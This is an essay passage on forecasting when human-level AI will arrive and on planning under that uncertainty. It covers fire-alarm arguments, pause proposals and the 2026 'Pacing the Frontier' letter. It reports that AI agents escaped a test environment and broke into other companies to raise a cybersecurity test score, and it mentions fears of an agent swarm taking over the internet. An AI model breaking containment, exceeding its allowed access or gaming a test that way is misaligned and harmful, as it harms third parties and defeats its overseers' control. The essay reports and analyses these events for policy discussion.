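The twelve hardware parity dates calculated earlier from Moravec's starting point show what a curve adds. They run from 2016 to 2066. Suppose someone thinks all twelve equally likely. The chance of parity by 2026 is then one in three, and so is the chance that it comes after 2045. The middle of the range is about 2033, but a planner who wrote down only "2033" would have thrown away most of what the table contains. (Equal weights are arbitrary, and a user who trusted Moravec's retina more than Kurzweil's neurons would choose others.)

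The program used a log-normal distribution for most questions, according to The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This distribution suits a quantity that people know only to within some factor. If the median estimate is 20 years, a wait of less than 10 years is as likely as one of more than 40. The curve extends much further on the late side than the early side, so the average date falls later than the median.

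Users could change the numbers in the model but not its structure. If the builders had left out the path that AI would take, the curve could be too narrow whatever numbers users entered. Armstrong drew a similar lesson from his study of old predictions. In a talk to the institute, which he described on the Oxford Uehiro blog, he advised everyone to widen their error bars and said that anyone who names a date with great confidence is probably wrong.

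In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Muehlhauser and Salamon, both then at the Singularity Institute, argued only that there was "a substantial chance" of human-level AI before 2100, that there was a good chance an intelligence explosion would follow, and that an uncontrolled one could destroy everything people value. They refused to tell a detailed story of how it would happen, because a story with many steps is improbable even if each step is likely. Ten steps that are each 90 percent likely have only a 35 percent chance of all happening. They listed events that might delay AI, such as an end to Moore's law or the collapse of society, and others that might hasten it, such as better algorithms and larger collections of data.

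A forecast of "before 2100" is much easier to defend than 2010 or 2029. It is also nearly impossible to check, which was Charles Platt's complaint about AI forecasts in 1993. Nor does it help someone choose between a three-year project and a thirty-year one. To do that, they need at least a rough idea of how the probability is spread over the years in between.

### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky gave a reason for urgency that did not depend on a date. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he began with a 1960s experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in forms. The smoke was reported by 75 percent of students who were alone, but by only 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because everybody hears it together, so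 nobody looks foolish for leaving, and less because it proves there is a fire.

In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Eliezer Yudkowsky expected no clear signal that AI was close, and he thought researchers would keep disagreeing about it until it was very close. Even inventors misjudge their own progress. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one.

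Yudkowsky argued that anyone who waits for general agreement before starting work on AI risk has in effect decided to start too late. He was not claiming that AI was near.

His examples are one-sided, since he could have found as many inventions that experts expected soon but that came late or never, such as the nanotechnology he forecast himself. The argument would also have sounded as convincing in 1965, when Good published his paper, so no one can use it to decide how much effort to make in a particular year. It is still a reason to begin the work that takes longest.

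### Two measures and three dates

An example with invented numbers shows how planning for a single deadline differs from planning for a distribution of possible dates. Suppose that AI arrives in 5, 15 or 40 years, and that planners can fund one of two measures. The fast one, perhaps a safety test that companies can adopt within a year, lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points whenever AI arrives. The slow one, perhaps a treaty, lowers it by 5 points but takes 12 years to put in place.

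| AI arrives in | Probability | Fast measure lowers risk by | Slow measure lowers risk by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.3 | 2 points | 0 |
| 15 years | 0.4 | 2 points | 5 points |
| 40 years | 0.3 | 2 points | 5 points |
| Expected value | | 2 points | 3.5 points |

The slow measure is better, even though it has a 30 percent chance of being useless. The chance of having 12 years is 70 percent, and the slow measure is better whenever that chance exceeds 40 percent, because 5 times the chance is then more than 2. Planners who were certain that AI would come in five years would value the slow measure at nothing and choose the fast one.

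Replacing the range with its average is a mistake in the other direction. The average here is 19.5 years, and planners who treated that as the date would value the slow measure at the full 5 points, ignoring that they might have only five years.

Delaying the treaty does far more harm than delaying the safety test. If planners start the treaty four years from now, it takes effect in year 16, too late for the middle case, and is worth 1.5 points instead of 3.5. The safety test could start in year four and still be ready in year five. A group that could pay for both, but start only one at a time, should therefore begin with the treaty. Yudkowsky drew nearly the opposite lesson in 2000, when a short deadline made slow institutions look like a waste of effort.

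### Should planners bet on an early date?

The table may be wrong to treat a point of risk as equally easy to remove in every case. In *Allocating Risk Mitigation across Time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford argued that, other things being equal, people should give priority to risks that might come early. More people will probably work on a danger as it becomes better known, and each extra worker adds less than the one before. If AI comes in 40 years, somebody else may start work in 2035 on a treaty that nobody starts today, but if it comes in five, the work will fall to the few people already doing it.

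Some of this would not change the example's result. To match the treaty, the fast measure would have to remove 7 points in the five-year case instead of 2 (0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.5), which is a large increase. But if others would achieve half of the treaty's benefit anyway, the treaty's value falls to 1.75 points, and the fast measure, still worth 2 points, becomes the better choice.

The objection can therefore reverse the choice, and it has some force for a small field. But it does not justify treating the date as fixed. Someone who plans for the five-year case because effort matters more in that case can still believe that AI will probably take longer, and can change plans if many more people join the work. Someone who believes in a fixed date has no such reason to reconsider until the date passes.

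### Changing the order of inventions

All of these calculations treat the arrival of AI as something people can prepare for but not alter. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom wrote that it was probably impossible to prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but that people could affect how fast different technologies develop and which comes first. He proposed a policy of differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. In biology, for instance, he wanted vaccines and sensors to be developed before new germ weapons.

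When a deadline cannot be moved, the only strategy is to work faster. Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 relied on speed because he did not think he could delay nanotechnology.

Yet he treated at least one trend as something people could control. In the same plan, he wanted people to keep Moore's law going because his AI would need the hardware. If a trend needs people to keep it going, they could also let it slow down. The computing trend behind so many of the predicted dates resulted from decisions about budgets and factories, and someone who fears where it leads can try to change those decisions.

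Differential development does not always mean slower AI. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that getting superintelligence early was desirable because it would help with other dangers, and that people would have to face its own dangers at some point anyway. Yudkowsky had held a similar position in 2000. Opinions later changed about which technology threatened people and which protected them. By 2012 Muehlhauser and Salamon were recommending "differential intellectual progress", which meant prioritizing work that reduces risk over work that increases it. The aim was now to develop the theory of safe AI before AI, where earlier it had been to develop AI before nanotechnology.

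The policy requires people to tell safety work from work that makes AI more capable, which is hard within a single field. A better understanding of how a neural network reaches its answers may help engineers find dangerous behaviour, but it may also help them build a more capable network. Slowing both kinds of work equally achieves nothing, because their results still arrive in the same order.

### Tying a slowdown to events

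In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The length of the pause was not tied to what any system could do. *Coordinated Pausing*, published later that year by the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed basing pauses on test results instead. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause, the others would pause similar work, and all would resume once they had adequate precautions. The paper cites a survey in which 93 percent of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous abilities.

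This kind of trigger suits people who do not know the date, because it works the same way in 2027 as in 2050. It depends on good tests and on the other companies keeping their word.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

The idea gained support inside the companies in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier".

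They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that outside experts thought the purpose was verification. A company that slows down alone falls behind, so it wants a neutral body to confirm that its rivals are slowing down too.

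The request makes sense as a slow measure of the kind in the example. Nobody can set up inspections of foreign data centres in a month, so a government that may want them in 2028 has to start well before it knows whether it will. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, said when he signed that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

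The careful wording attracted people who disagreed widely on other questions. Zvi Mowshowitz collected statements from the signatories in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought companies had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought an indefinite ban might become urgent, while another colleague signed but opposed stopping. The signatories included the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. But by one count on the first evening, only about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of those at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind.

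Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, thought the statement was far too mild. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90 percent, and that engineers would close a bridge at once over such a disagreement. He also doubted that security measures or oversight could restrain a machine that was improving itself. Mowshowitz agreed that the statement understated the danger but defended this as necessary to get the signatures. Other critics saw the statement as the first step towards an international tyranny.

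The break-in at Hugging Face was closer to a fire alarm than anything Yudkowsky had expected. Many employees might have signed without it, since Anthropic had already said in June that the world lacked such tools. But the break-in was public and hard to dispute, and a signed list lets each employee see that a thousand others are worried too. In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called the behaviour of recent models "a warning shot to us all" and urged the laboratories to pace development together.

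### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went beyond the letter and called for AI progress to slow immediately. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He thought such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

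He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

Amodei also explained why he had seen little point in pausing in 2023. The models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so using them to study the dangers would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026 the models had become worth studying, and he believed that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment, which means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

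If he is right, a year of delay helps little before there is anything to study and helps a great deal just before the systems become dangerous. This partly answers Goertzel's 2004 argument that safety research needs advanced systems to work on. But a group that wants to slow down at the last useful moment has to recognise that moment, which is difficult.

Amodei shared the old worry about lead times. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared lawmakers to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. Unlike Yudkowsky in 2000, he did not conclude that people should avoid politics. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should agree on voluntary standards while governments prepare the laws.

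Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk supported the proposal but expected companies to continue research at the same speed and withhold new abilities from the public. That would protect the public from misuse but would not address Amodei's first worry, because an unreleased model can still help design the next one.

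The governments whose help he needed were less friendly. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep an American monopoly. Some readers also suspected the proposal was marketing, since Anthropic was about to go public.

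### What had followed by December

In late September, the White House and six technology companies agreed on a voluntary accord that recommended outside checks. The White House also set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for a law with five elements: risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a way to pace the whole industry.

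Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than a hundred others. It was also testing a rule that a new model that advances the frontier may not, in its first 14 days, help make later models more capable. Amodei, its CEO, wanted the law to require 60 to 90 days.

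The waiting period would keep the intervals in Yudkowsky's argument from shrinking below a fixed length. If every generation of AI must wait 90 days before it works on the next, there can be at most about four generations a year, however fast the machines run. A 60-day wait allows six and a 14-day wait allows twenty-six, so Anthropic's own rule limits the pace much less than the one it wants from Congress. Neither rule limits how much each generation can improve on the last. The waiting period is meant to prevent an AI from designing its successor without human involvement, and Yudkowsky's institute originally set out to build something close to such an AI.

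OpenAI's leaders suggested a trigger based on ability in *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November. They proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. They wanted to measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and began publishing their own figures. Perplexity is easier to compare than most tests of intelligence if everyone uses the same text, but a good score does not show whether a model will break into another company's computers.

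Few of these promises are binding. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wrote that evaluators had not received the full employee-like access that the companies had announced, partly because the companies wanted to protect trade secrets. He also doubted that compulsory tests would matter unless somebody had to act on the results. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to act on AI, but a Columbia professor quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

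### Rivals who keep going

The oldest objection to slowing down, which Vinge raised in 1993, is that somebody else will keep going. Axios described the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer that all slow down together but gains by continuing, whatever the others do. Model releases that autumn gave some evidence for this. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of news and commentary, counts four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. In November, the same month it announced its delay, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

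Amodei estimated that American models were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and that American laboratories were a few months apart. If every American company stopped and Chinese companies continued at their current pace, the Chinese companies would catch up and start advancing the frontier again within a year. That falls short of the year or two he hoped to gain. The delay would be longer if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, because they would soon run out of new ones to copy.

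Amodei proposed lengthening the American lead through tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection for trained models, and measures to stop rivals from training their systems on the outputs of American ones. These measures would allow more time for an American slowdown, but they also give China a reason to believe they are meant to hold it back, and Amodei needs China's cooperation for his third step.

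Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but not at all about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also expected the largest companies to write the rules to suit themselves. These concerns are a reason to design the agency carefully, with public procedures and appeals. Amodei did ask for a defined process to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions.

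The argument about rivals can also obscure a disagreement over whether a pause is desirable at all. Amodei called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first and partly because he believes that companies can build it safely and that its benefits are great. Mowshowitz asked whether he would accept an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If he would, the obstacle is verifying compliance, a problem that inspectors and treaties could solve. Otherwise, he and Soares would still disagree about pausing even with a perfect treaty.
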